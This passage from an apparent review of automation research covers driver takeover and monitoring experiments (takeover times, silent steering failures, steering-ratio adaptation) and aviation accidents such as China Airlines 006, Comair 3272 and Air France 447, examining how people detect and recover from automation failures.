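The ten drivers who did nothing may have seen the car, since a vehicle a hand's width from the bumper is hard to overlook if one is watching the road at all. Some may have assumed that the automation would open up a gap, as it was supposed to do, and so detected the hazard but not the failure. Others may have noticed both too late to think that braking would help. The researchers saw the outcome as a sign of complacency, but no single response, such as pressing the brake, can distinguish between these possibilities.

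The drivers' heart rates don't settle the matter either. De Winter and colleagues report that the average was 73.4 beats per minute before the emergency and fell to a minimum of 71.9 during it. Frightened drivers' heart rates would be expected to rise, but the heart often slows briefly when something catches a person's attention, and the minimum of a varying measurement tends to be lower than an earlier average.

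The experiment also did not test the same emergency with people driving by hand. They would presumably have braked when a car cut in so close, but we don't know how many would have done so in time.

### Does attention shrink when there is little to do?

Wickens and Kessel had assumed that monitoring leaves more attention free than controlling, which should help people notice a failure. In *Malleable attentional resources theory* (2002), Young and Stanton proposed that low workload might have the opposite effect because a person's attentional capacity shrinks to fit a lighter workload. On this account, a driver with little to do has less total attention available. When a failure suddenly makes the task demanding, the driver may have too little attention to handle an emergency that the same person could have handled while driving by hand.

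The first part of the argument has good support. On questionnaires that run from 0 to 100, average workload across 32 studies was 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control and 22.7 when the automation also steered. Low workload also coincided with poor responses in the Southampton experiment, where drivers with cruise control had more attention to spare for a second task, and a third of them crashed. The theory predicts this, but misplaced trust in the system would also explain it.

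Young and Stanton (2007), in *Back to the future*, measured how quickly skilled and unskilled drivers braked under two levels of automation. The drivers took much longer to brake than those in earlier studies of manual driving, though differences between the experiments in simulators, hazards or instructions could account for some of the gap.

If attention shrinks as workload falls, drivers should do worse when the automation controls steering as well as speed. The evidence is mixed. In an experiment by Strand and colleagues with 18 people in each group, drivers passed the last point at which they could avoid a braking car in 43% of cases with full automation and in 22% with cruise control alone. Young's own simulator study from 2000 found almost no difference. The automation failed just as the car ahead began to brake, and 27 of 44 drivers responded when they had cruise control alone, compared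 with 25 of 44 when the car also steered itself.

The same study suggests that expectation has a stronger influence. Only 16 of the 44 drivers responded in the first trial, but 36 responded in the second, when they knew from the first failure that another could happen. The theory could also explain this improvement if the first failure made drivers work harder at monitoring and so restored their capacity. But that explanation makes the theory hard to test unless researchers measure capacity separately from the response to the failure.

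The number of second tasks that drivers complete cannot test the theory without a record of where they looked. De Winter and colleagues found that drivers completed 2.6 times as many tasks on a screen in the car when automation controlled both steering and speed as when they drove by hand. This does not necessarily contradict the theory, because drivers could also look at the screen for longer. If the share of time they spent looking at it rose from 30% to 90%, they had three times as long and completed fewer tasks per second of looking, as the theory predicts. If it rose from 40% to 90%, they completed more tasks per second of looking.

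Studies of drivers who had a reason to watch the road provide better evidence against a general loss of capacity. When experimenters told people to look for objects around the car, those using automation often noticed more than those driving by hand. They noticed less when they were busy with something unrelated to driving. Where drivers direct their attention may therefore matter more than how much attention they have. Monitoring for long periods can also be stressful and tiring, so a driver who responds late after an hour may be strained by the effort of monitoring rather than making too little effort.

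### Silent steering failures

Researchers now call a failure silent when the car gives no alert, which leaves detection to the driver.

In an early test in 2005, Omae and colleagues put 30 people in a real automated car on a test track and told them that the steering might fail and that they would have to intervene. Eight still fell asleep during the drives, and others read or used their phones. The steering wheel then suddenly began to turn at 270 degrees per second while the car was moving at 10 to 15 km/h. The median response time was about one second, but some people took more than five, especially when the failure came after an hour of driving. A spinning steering wheel is very conspicuous, so the longest times probably reflect how far those people had withdrawn from the task.

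Less dramatic failures take longer to notice. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) studied silent failures in a simulator while some drivers did other tasks. Responses were slower and more variable on straight roads than on bends, where the car left its path sooner. Drivers doing another task also responded more slowly and left their lane more often.

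Mole and colleagues varied the severity of the failure more systematically. Each trial lasted 15 seconds and took the driver into a bend with a radius of 80 metres. Partway through, the computer added a constant error to the rate at which the car was turning. The error ranged from almost too small to matter to large enough that the car would soon have left the road. Drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. Each of four standard failures occurred six times, mixed with 24 others so that drivers could not learn exactly what to expect. In some blocks, drivers also had to listen for and count target letters.

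The researchers scored each response by its safety margin:

time left at takeover = time to the road edge at the start of the failure − response time

If a failure would take the car to the edge in 4.7 seconds and the driver responds after 2 seconds, 2.7 seconds remain. This remaining time is a more informative score than the response time alone, because two seconds may be enough for a slow drift but too long for a fast one. However, the calculation treated the car as a single point, and the wheels on one side of a real car would cross the edge sooner.

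Drivers took longer to respond to milder failures, and their responses varied more. This fits the idea from Gai's experiment that people accumulate evidence, since a small steering error takes longer to produce a noticeable deviation. It also fits the simpler explanation that some drivers noticed a slow drift immediately but waited to see whether it mattered, which was sensible given their instructions to keep the car within the road edges. In about one trial in seven, the driver had not taken over by the end. A separate button for reporting the failure would have shown how many of these drivers had noticed it.

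Mole and colleagues used the results to predict the outcomes of other failures, taking into account how responses vary between drivers and from one occasion to the next for the same driver. They predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible scenarios. Averages would have hidden some of this danger. If one driver always responds in 1 second and another in 3, their average of 2 seconds is fast enough for a failure that leaves 2.5 seconds, but the second driver goes off the road.

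The conditions probably improved the drivers' performance, though. Something went wrong in every trial, at least slightly, so they expected a failure several times a minute, even more often than the participants at Illinois did. Drivers are likely to respond more slowly to a first failure after months of reliable automated driving.

### Hands on or off the wheel

Carmakers and regulators increasingly allow drivers to supervise partial automation with their hands off the wheel. In *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better During a Level-2 Silent Failure?* (2025), Hussain, Large and Harvey compared how the two groups respond when the automation fails silently. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after an average of 3.7 seconds, compared with 8.5 seconds for those with their hands off. All the hands-on drivers steered before the car crossed the edge of its lane.

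Moving the hands to the wheel should take about a second, which doesn't explain most of the 4.8-second difference. Hands-on drivers may have felt the wheel stop correcting the car's path, or holding it may have kept their attention on steering. They could also have steered without consciously noticing anything, by tightening their grip or making the small corrections that experienced drivers make by habit. In that case they would, in a sense, have started to recover before they detected the failure, as with the unnoticed corrections that some pilots made at Delft.

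Both groups monitored the automation, and neither chose the steering inputs. If the advantage came from what drivers felt through their hands, touching the wheel can give them some of the benefit of control without having to steer, as holding the column may have done for the pilots at Delft.

Contact with the wheel should help much less when the automation steers smoothly but has misread the road. If it keeps to its lane but fails to recognise a stopped vehicle, for example, the wheel feels normal and the only evidence of the failure is outside the car. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied such silent failures with 48 people, using displays projected onto the view of the road to help drivers anticipate trouble. Such a display can reveal a failure only if it shows what the automation has recognised or intends to do, so that the driver can compare this with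 the road.

### Testing the Illinois claim in a car

None of these driving experiments tests Wickens and Kessel's claim as they made it. Desmond and colleagues matched the event across the two roles but measured steering. The braking experiments also compared the roles, but they used hazards in traffic instead of changes in the car's dynamics. The failures in the studies by Mole and colleagues and by Hussain and colleagues were most like the Illinois failures in that they came without warning, but all the participants were monitors.

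In a direct test, experimenters would change the car's response to steering in the same way for people driving and people supervising the automation, for instance by lowering the grip of the front tyres, and ask them to press a button as soon as anything felt or looked different. The simulator should move, because people can feel a car slide or slow down before they see it. Two thirds of the experiments in de Winter and colleagues' workload analysis used stationary simulators.

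The answer would depend on the design of the automation. A car's automatic steering may hide the failure, whereas the autopilot at Illinois probably made it more visible. The steering system measures the car's position in the lane and turns the wheel further if the car does not respond enough. On a slippery bend, it could keep the car in the middle of the lane until the tyres had no grip left. A driver with both hands on the wheel might feel that it had turned unusually far, but a driver looking only at the road would see little sign of trouble until the car began to slide.

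## Driving simulator experiments on taking back control

When a car with conditional automation signals the driver to take over, the driver doesn't have to discover a hidden failure but still has to look up, work out the problem, take hold of the wheel and steer or brake safely. Experiments on these takeovers therefore test recovery, although many measure only how long the driver takes to make the first movement.

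### The usual experiment

A volunteer sits in a simulator and reads, watches a film or uses a tablet while the car drives itself along a motorway. A tone, a light or a vibration then signals that the volunteer must take over, often because crashed vehicles are blocking the lane. The time budget is the time from this signal until the car would hit the obstacle or the automation would stop working.

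Researchers record when the driver first looks at the road, touches the wheel, and steers or brakes. The most common measure is takeover time. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, define it as the time from the request to the driver's intervention. If there is no request, it is measured from the event that calls for a response. Many experimenters count an intervention once the steering wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10%. A driver can meet this criterion by turning the wheel slightly and then steer badly.

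Other measures describe the driving after the driver takes back control. The standard deviation of lane position measures how much the car wanders from side to side, and the variability of the steering angle measures how much the driver is correcting. Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, and experimenters report its lowest value. If a driver travelling at 108 km/h (30 metres per second) swerves out of the lane 45 metres before a stopped vehicle, the minimum time to collision is 1.5 seconds.

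The table shows the effect of takeover time at that speed. The time budget is 7 seconds, so the stopped vehicle is 210 metres away when the request sounds. The last column gives the steady braking needed to stop just short of the vehicle.

| Takeover time | Distance covered before the driver acts | Distance left | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 60 m | 150 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 2.72 s | 82 m | 128 m | 3.5 m/s² |
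| 4.0 s | 120 m | 90 m | 5.0 m/s² |
| 5.0 s | 150 m | 60 m | 7.5 m/s² |
| 6.0 s | 180 m | 30 m | 15.0 m/s² |

The second row uses the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found. A car on a dry road can brake at roughly 8 or 9 m/s², so a driver who acts after 5 seconds can only just stop, and one who acts after 6 has to steer around the obstacle. Each further second of delay increases the deceleration needed to stop by more than the one before.

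### What lengthens takeover time

Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. In all of them, drivers had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals before taking over. The experiments gave 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds.

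The next table shows how takeover time changed when researchers compared two conditions within the same experiment.

| Comparison | Average change | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Visual task that leaves the hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
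| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed instead of alert | +1.19 s | Four or five |
| Sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s | Four or five |
| Driver could anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Four or five |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Four or five |

Takeover time seems to depend more on what drivers are holding than on how mentally occupied they are. Tasks that loaded memory or hearing had no clear effect, and neither did the driver's age.

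Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 520 averages, in which each factor multiplies the takeover time. For an urgent takeover at Level 3 or above, with an audible request and a visual task on a fixed screen, the model gives 2.15 seconds. Holding the device instead multiplies this by 1.26, and having to take other road users into account multiplies it by 1.20. Together they raise the time to about 3.25 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 33 metres further than it would in 2.15 seconds. For Level 2, where the driver is already supposed to be supervising, the model gives 1.62 seconds.

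Drivers take over more slowly when they have a larger time budget. Zhang and colleagues explain this with Heikki Summala's distinction, drawn for ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to. Given more time, drivers check the mirrors and settle into the seat before they act. In an earlier review, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found average takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. Drivers with longer budgets still had more time left when they acted, about 4 seconds with the longest budget compared with 1.9 with the shortest. A short takeover time is therefore a poor goal for designers, and Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors with a longer range.

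The overall average is probably too low for real driving. Most of the experiments tested the same people more than once, and people are about a second faster the second time. The average also leaves out drivers who never responded, because they had no takeover time, just as missed failures had no latency in the tracking experiments. Only five of the experiments used a real car. Averages are also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Conditions with longer average takeover times tended to have a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), but Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how large a time budget is safe.

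Other reviewers have been less cautious. Radlmayr and Bengler concluded in 2015 that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take back control, and Walch and colleagues suggested in 2017 that 10 seconds seems adequate.

### A quick response and unsteady steering

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered takeover time but not the quality of driving afterwards. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review (Liang, 2025), nevertheless credits them with finding that longer time budgets also improve takeover performance. That may well be true, since Radlmayr and Bengler reached the same conclusion from eleven studies.

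*Getting back into the loop* (Mole, Lappi and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 53 papers on drivers resuming control. One reported an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues in which the takeover was not urgent. Visual distraction made little difference to how soon drivers looked at the road or put their hands on the wheel, but it did affect how they steered afterwards.

Tyron Louw, Natasha Merat and their colleagues at Leeds recorded where drivers were looking 200 milliseconds after they took over. Depending on the condition, only 35% to 55% of glances were on the centre of the road, so many drivers had taken over, by the usual definition, while looking somewhere else. People normally steer towards a point they are looking at one or two seconds ahead, so a driver looking elsewhere lacks the information needed to steer smoothly. The Leeds group also found that drivers who had looked at the road least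 during automation were the most likely to crash.

An experiment by Navarro and colleagues in 2016 comes closest to separating how drivers recover from when they notice the hazard. Some drivers steered by hand throughout, while others controlled only the speed until they had to steer around an obstacle. Both groups looked at the obstacle at about the same time, but the drivers who had just taken over steering swerved more sharply. This difference can't be due to a late first look, but those drivers may have taken longer to decide what to do or to get hold of the wheel.

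In several experiments, drivers steered more smoothly in the situations where they responded earlier, but those situations also differed in urgency. An urgent hazard can make drivers respond both quickly and violently. Zhang and colleagues mention several experiments in which drivers with little time, or a heavy mental load, responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. To find out whether responding sooner improves control, experimenters would have to compare fast and slow responses to the same hazard with the same time budget.

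Measures of steering quality can also mislead. A driver who holds the car steadily against the edge of the lane has a very low standard deviation of lane position, and a car that stays exactly where it should be may need many quick corrections to keep it there. In another experiment, Eriksson and Stanton found that lane position was much the same with and without earlier automation, but the variability of the steering angle differed greatly, so lane position alone would not have shown the extra work. Some researchers have found that the car wanders most in the first few seconds after a takeover and settles within a few more.

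### Resuming control of a car that steers differently

Unsteady steering may come from looking in the wrong place, but it can also come from an outdated internal model of the car. If a driver hands over control on a slow street and takes it back on a motorway, the same turn of the wheel changes the car's direction much faster. In *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) tested how people steer when the car's response has changed since they last controlled it. This is the nearest driving counterpart to the Illinois experiments on changes in dynamics, but it tested recovery rather than detection, because the drivers knew about the change beforehand.

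The experiment took place on a test course with X1, a research car built at Stanford University. X1 has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so a computer can change how the car responds. Russell's doctoral thesis, *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties* (2015), describes the experiment in detail. Ten drivers did the main experiment and 12 others tested a heavier steering wheel, which matches the total of 22 drivers in the published study.

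Each run lasted about 15 seconds. The car accelerated by itself to 8 metres per second (29 km/h) while the driver steered down a lane marked by cones. Near the end of the straight, a light showed whether to move left or right, and the driver changed lanes and stopped between two cones. The car then steered itself back to the start while the driver controlled only its speed. Drivers did four runs with normal steering, ten with altered steering and six with normal steering again.

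Russell changed the steering ratio from 15 to 2. This ratio is the number of degrees the steering wheel must turn to turn the road wheels by one degree. To turn the road wheels by 6 degrees, drivers had to turn the steering wheel by 90 degrees before the change and by 12 degrees after it. In the terms of the tracking experiments, gain increased 7.5-fold and control order stayed the same.

The reason for choosing such a large change follows from a formula for a car in a steady turn:

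rate of turn = U × δ / [N × (L + KU²)]

Here U is the speed, δ is the steering wheel angle, N is the steering ratio and L is the distance between the axles. K describes whether the car turns less readily as it goes faster. When K is zero, dividing N by 7.5 has the same effect on the rate of turn as multiplying the speed by 7.5, for example from 14 to 108 km/h.

### Ten runs to adjust

On the first run with the altered steering, drivers turned the wheel back and forth much more often and reached the peak of the lane-change movement too early, and the car's rotation became several times jerkier. All these changes were statistically significant. Some of the jerkiness would have occurred even if drivers had known exactly how to steer, because the new ratio magnified every small tremor of the hand. But that magnification can't explain the extra reversals, because Russell counted them at the steering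 wheel.

The measures moved back towards normal over the ten runs, and by the last one they no longer differed significantly from the runs before the change. But average jerkiness and steering speed were still slightly raised, and a test with ten people could miss a small difference, so the recovery may not have been complete.

When the normal ratio returned, drivers made the opposite error. On the first run, the lane-change movement peaked too late, and Kubota (2016) writes in Stanford's news service that drivers did not turn the wheel far enough. This after-effect is good evidence that they had learned a new relation between the wheel and the car. If they had just been more careful with the altered steering, they should have returned to their old way of driving immediately.

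Drivers had advance warning both times and could try out the steering on the straight, but they made the errors anyway. They could know that the steering had changed and still need practice to use it. The errors had modest consequences and did not cause drivers to miss the turn.

It is less clear how long the adjustment takes. In their review, Mole and colleagues describe it as taking more than a minute. Ten runs add up to about two and a half minutes of steering, but they were spread over roughly half an hour because each run and return took about three minutes. Russell's statistical tests compared only the first and last altered runs with the earlier ones, so they do not show when drivers had adjusted. Van Ham and colleagues cite two to five seconds for adaptation in tracking tasks, where people control the system without breaks.

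The experiment did not include drivers who were steering when the ratio changed. It therefore shows that people need practice after a sudden change in steering, but not that automation made the adjustment harder. A driver who steers by hand while accelerating from a slow street to a motorway can adjust a little at a time. Automation may matter mainly because it lets the whole change build up before the driver touches the wheel again.

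Changing the ratio is also an imperfect stand-in for changing the speed. At high speed, a car pointing slightly to one side crosses the lane sooner, an effect the slow test car did not reproduce. But drivers have years of practice steering at motorway speeds, and they can see and hear that the car is going fast, whereas no one has that experience with a ratio of 2 at 29 km/h. A real change in speed could therefore be more dangerous than the change in ratio, or easier to handle.

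### Heavier, reversed and slippery steering

For the other 12 drivers, the steering became heavier, as if the power assistance had failed. They needed about twice as much force to turn the wheel but had to turn it by the same angle as before. Their steering barely changed, and the car's rotation became only about 10% jerkier on the first run. Drivers seem to rely more on how far they turn the wheel than on how hard it is to turn.

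In one of two further experiments in Russell's thesis, 11 drivers had to turn the wheel left to go right. Two left the course on their first attempt, and two others hit cones on at least one run. Most measures returned towards normal over ten runs, but the timing of the lane change varied erratically. Some drivers repeated instructions to themselves, such as "steer left to turn right", and Russell suggests that this conscious strategy may have competed with the automatic adjustment.

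In the other experiment, the computer steered all four wheels to imitate a car on ice. Drivers who steered gently stayed within the available grip and experienced little change, while those who steered sharply made the car slide and then had to adapt. Gentle steering is safer on ice but gives the driver less evidence that the road is slippery, so it could hinder detection while helping recovery.

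### Watching the road while the car speeds up

Drivers in Russell's experiment could not see the change in steering before they took over. A change in speed is visible, so an attentive driver might adjust to it during automation. Mole, Markkula and colleagues (2019) tested this with 20 people in a simulator (*Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*).

Optic flow is the movement of the scene across a person's view as they travel. The researchers made the ground appear to pass 50% faster or slower while the car's true speed stayed at 30 miles per hour. People steering by hand turn too far into a bend when the ground seems to move faster, and not far enough when it seems to move slower.

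Each trial began with 10 to 12 seconds of automatic steering around a bend, during which the car drifted towards the outside of the lane. The driver took hold of the wheel at one tone and took control at a second tone two seconds later. They then had 10 seconds to bring the car back to the middle. The false speed appeared during automation, during manual steering or during both. If drivers adjusted to the false speed while the car steered itself, they should have made errors after taking over, even when the ground then moved normally.

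The table shows the difference in average lane position between the fast and slow illusions. A positive number means that drivers steered further towards the inside of the bend with the fast illusion than with the slow one.

| When the false speed appeared | Likely range of the difference (95%) |
|---|---|
| Only during automation | −7.5 to 2.2 cm |
| Only during manual steering | 2.6 to 16.6 cm |
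| During both | 3.5 to 18 cm |

The illusion affected steering only if it was present while people steered. The researchers concluded that drivers had probably not adjusted during automation, and that someone who hands over control at 30 miles per hour and takes it back at 45 may steer as if still going 30. They thought it unlikely that drivers had adjusted and then readjusted almost instantly, because the steering error normally takes a few seconds to develop.

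Another possible explanation is that people steer directly by the movement they see at that moment, without storing any adjustment. An illusion that had already ended would then have no effect, and drivers taking over at a speed that really was higher could steer by the correct movement straight away. The automated periods were also very short, and the simulator's seat did not move, so drivers could not feel the car accelerate. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that watching is enough, but it does not show that drivers would steer badly after a real change in speed.

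Research outside driving supports the idea that people need to act to adjust. Mole and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had been running on a treadmill later walked more slowly than usual, because their sense of speed had changed. The effect disappeared when other people pushed them in a wheelchair. In another experiment, by Brett Fajen, people adjusted to a change in a brake's strength even though they could not reliably tell that it had changed. McDonnell's participants in the 1960s also recovered from a change without properly detecting it. Russell's drivers, by contrast, knew about the change but could not yet steer well.

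### Gradual handover and shared steering

If drivers need to steer in order to adjust, the automation could return control gradually, as Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed in 2008. With shared steering, the automation and the driver both apply force to the same wheel, and the automation reduces its share over several seconds. Suppose a bend requires 3 newton metres of torque at the wheel. The automation could supply all 3 at first, then 2, then 1 and finally none, while the driver makes up the difference. The driver would feel how far the wheel has to turn before having to steer alone.

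The evidence from Stanford gives this idea some indirect support. Drivers coped well when the force on the wheel changed, so a gradual loss of assistance should not confuse them much. In a simulator, Deborne and colleagues also found that people who were already steering adjusted within a few seconds to a wheel that pulled more strongly towards the centre. Neither experiment tested gradual handover, and drivers may dislike it. A 2014 experiment by Franck Mars and colleagues suggested that varying the automation's share of the steering can reduce acceptance.

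Gradual handover also takes time. A car at 108 km/h travels 180 metres during a six-second transfer, and the transfer would leave one second of a seven-second time budget. Gradual handover is better suited to a planned handover before a motorway exit than to an obstacle in the lane.

Another remedy is to keep drivers' hands on the wheel. In the experiment by Hussain and colleagues, drivers with their hands on the wheel responded faster to unannounced failures. Evidence for announced takeovers is less direct, because Zhang and colleagues excluded experiments that required a hand on the wheel. But their result for handheld devices suggests that keeping the hands free helps, and they recommend banning such devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

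It is not known whether holding the wheel also keeps the driver's internal model up to date. A driver holding the wheel would feel the automation make smaller steering movements as the car went faster, much as the pilots at Delft felt the column move. But the drivers in the optic-flow experiment had their hands off the wheel during automation. Repeating the experiment with a real change of speed, and with half the drivers holding the moving wheel, would show whether feeling it move helps.

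Designers can also prepare drivers before the handover. Pradhan and colleagues tested a display and voice that described what lay ahead and how the automation would behave, and compared them with alerts that responded only to inattention. In the seconds before a takeover, drivers looked at the road 77% of the time with the descriptions and 58% without them. With the descriptions, they also looked away more during automation, 60% of the time rather than 52%, perhaps because they trusted the system to tell them when to look up. Only seven people took part, and the researchers did not measure how well they steered after taking over.

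## Accidents and road data

Crews and drivers in real accidents had much less reason to expect something to go wrong than participants in the simulator experiments usually did. Accident investigators also follow events to the end, so they can often tell whether people noticed a problem late or noticed it in time and then handled it badly.

### An engine failure over the Pacific

The Boeing 747 in Kaber and Endsley's example was China Airlines Flight 006, flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. In their account, the pilot did not notice the trouble until the autopilot could no longer compensate. But the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) that the crew noticed the engine trouble early but missed what the autopilot was doing to compensate for it.

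At 41,000 feet, turbulence made the airspeed vary, and the automatic throttle reduced the power and then restored it. Three engines sped up again, but the outer right engine did not. The flight engineer saw this on the gauges and tried moving the throttle by hand. With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further left.

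| Time since the engine failed to speed up | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 32 s | The engine stops producing power altogether |
| 3 min 1 s | The first officer asks air traffic control for a lower altitude |
| 3 min 20 s | The captain starts a descent through the autopilot |
| 3 min 40 s | The captain disconnects the autopilot, with the wheel about 23 degrees to the left |
| 6 min 3 s | The aircraft is in fairly stable flight at 9,577 feet |

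The captain spent most of the first 3 minutes and 40 seconds watching the airspeed fall. His other instruments gave little warning. The attitude indicator showed level wings or a very slight bank to the left, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees. The wheel did show the growing imbalance, but he did not regularly check it, and his hands were not on it. By the end, the autopilot had reached the limit of its control over roll, equivalent to about 22 degrees of wheel movement.

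The captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The aircraft rolled further to the right, and the first officer told him it was banking. He tried to correct the bank but became disoriented, and the aircraft dived into cloud. Both pilots thought their attitude indicators had failed, and the flight engineer thought the other three engines had stopped. The NTSB concluded that neither had happened. The captain regained control only when the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries.

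The crew therefore detected the engine failure promptly but the imbalance late. Recovery then failed for partly separate reasons, since the captain knew the aircraft was banking but could not work out its attitude. In its training manual, Boeing told pilots to adjust the rudder until the wheel was nearly centred before disconnecting the autopilot, and to keep a firm hold on the controls. If the captain had done this, he would have taken over an aircraft that was close to balanced.

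The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. Tiredness may also have contributed, since it was after two in the morning in Taipei and he had slept for only about two hours during the flight.

When discussing why people make poor monitors, the NTSB cited Kessel and Wickens's 1978 paper and Young's 1969 article. The experiments in those papers don't match this accident well, because they tested sudden changes in how a system responds to control. The Delft engine failure is a closer match, and monitoring did not delay its detection. The NTSB also cited a report on a NASA workshop with the aviation industry to argue that a pilot needs time to assess the situation before taking over. That argument fits the accident better.

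The NTSB thought the captain would probably have been more alert to the imbalance if he had flown by hand from the start. This is plausible, because he would have had to hold the control wheel to one side himself. But hand-flying would also have left him less attention for the engine and the airspeed.

Van den Eijkel describes a similar imbalance that led to the loss of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021. As the Boeing 737 climbed away from Jakarta in a right turn, the left engine's thrust lever moved back while the right one stayed at climb power. The autopilot turned the wheel to the right but could not maintain the turn, and the aircraft slowly rolled left. The crew noticed only when an alert warned of the bank angle. According to van den Eijkel, the wheel's position then made them think the aircraft was banking too far to the right, so the pilot steered left and rolled it onto its back.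 Everyone on board died. A moving wheel can help pilots detect a problem, but it shows the autopilot's correction, which a startled pilot may mistake for what the aircraft is doing.

### Ice under the autopilot

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184, a twin-propeller ATR 72, was circling over Indiana while it waited to land in Chicago. According to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, freezing drizzle built up a ridge of ice on the wings, behind the inflatable rubber strips meant to break ice off. The ridge disturbed the airflow over the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft, and the air then pushed them to one side instead of returning them to the centre.

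The autopilot was flying a descent when the ailerons began to move. About half a second later, they swung sharply to the right and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rolled 77 degrees to the right within several seconds. It started to roll back, but the ailerons swung again and it rolled completely over. Eighteen seconds after the ailerons first moved, the aircraft was diving through 4,900 feet. All 68 people on board died.

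The crew already knew about the ice, since the flight recorder shows that the de-icing system had come on 16 minutes earlier. They had no warning of its effect on the ailerons, and once that effect appeared, they had almost no time between detecting it and taking over. According to the NTSB findings that the FAA posted in 2022, holding the wings level required 60 pounds of force on the control wheel. Even a pilot with both hands on the wheel would have had to respond to that force almost instantly. The recorded sequence does not clearly show that the autopilot had been masking a gradual problem, so this accident is weaker evidence of masking than Flight 006.

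American and French investigators disagreed about the other causes. The NTSB emphasised the aircraft's susceptibility to this kind of ice and weaknesses in its certification. It also thought the accident might not have happened if the FAA had done more about the icing recommendations the NTSB made in 1981. The French authority, the BEA, blamed the crew for staying in known icing conditions against company policy. It added that the airline and its crews had been warned that severe icing could make the autopilot disconnect and the aircraft roll.

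Comair Flight 3272 is a clearer case of an autopilot opposing a problem that the crew had not noticed. On 9 January 1997, the Embraer EMB-120, another propeller aircraft, was approaching Detroit with a thin, rough layer of ice on its wings, which the pilots may have been unable to see. According to the FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT*, air traffic control had told them to slow to 150 knots, and the autopilot was making a left turn at 4,000 feet. As the bank passed 23 degrees, the autopilot turned the control wheel right to counter it, but the bank kept increasing. Beyond 45 degrees, the stall warning came on and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft rapidly rolled to 140 degrees and dived into the ground, killing all 29 people on board.

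The NTSB's *Comair Findings* state that the pilots "might not have perceived" the aircraft's worsening performance because the autopilot was on. The NTSB was more confident that pilots flying by hand would have noticed the extra force needed on the wheel and changed something, such as their speed. It also thought a warning might have helped if it had sounded when the bank first exceeded the autopilot's normal limit. Such a warning would have addressed detection, but the crew had barely begun their recovery by the time the aircraft was almost upside down.

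Many decisions made before the flight contributed to the accident. EMB-120s had already been in six incidents involving ice, and in April 1996 Embraer revised its manual to tell pilots to switch on the wing de-icing at the first sign of ice. Comair did not adopt the change because it believed inflating the rubber strips too early could leave a shell of ice that the strips could no longer break. Later tests found no evidence of this on the EMB-120. The NTSB's probable cause concerned the FAA's standards for icing, de-icing procedures and minimum speeds. The crew's decision to fly slowly without extending the flaps and the airline's unclear guidance on speed were contributing factors.

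### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying over the Atlantic. The speed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected with an alarm rather than masking the problem. The two co-pilots noticed at once, and within about ten seconds both had said that something was wrong with the speed display. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) is therefore almost entirely about recovery.

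The aircraft also responded differently when the pilot took the controls, because the flight computers had switched to a backup set of rules called alternate law. In roll, his stick now moved the control surfaces directly, so he had to correct any rolling himself. In pitch, the aircraft still stayed close to level flight if he left the stick alone, but the protections that normally prevent a stall were gone. He pulled the nose up while making large roll corrections that kept the aircraft rocking.

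Russell's drivers had also over-corrected when they first steered a car with an altered response, although they knew about the change in advance. The BEA's possible reasons for the pilot's nose-up inputs include difficulty with the different rules for roll and pitch, shock at the disconnection, a wish to climb out of the cloud and the lack of any training in hand-flying at high altitude. The recordings cannot show how much the changed control law contributed, especially as the BEA says the rules for pitch had hardly changed.

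The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. A pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose, but the pilot at the controls mostly held it up. He may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast, since he later said he had that impression and moved to reduce thrust. The captain returned from his rest break about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

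The stall warning became misleading. Whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the sensor readings the warning depended on, so it went silent while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. At least twice, he then raised the nose and the warning stopped. Someone judging his actions by the warning would have wrongly concluded that raising the nose helped.

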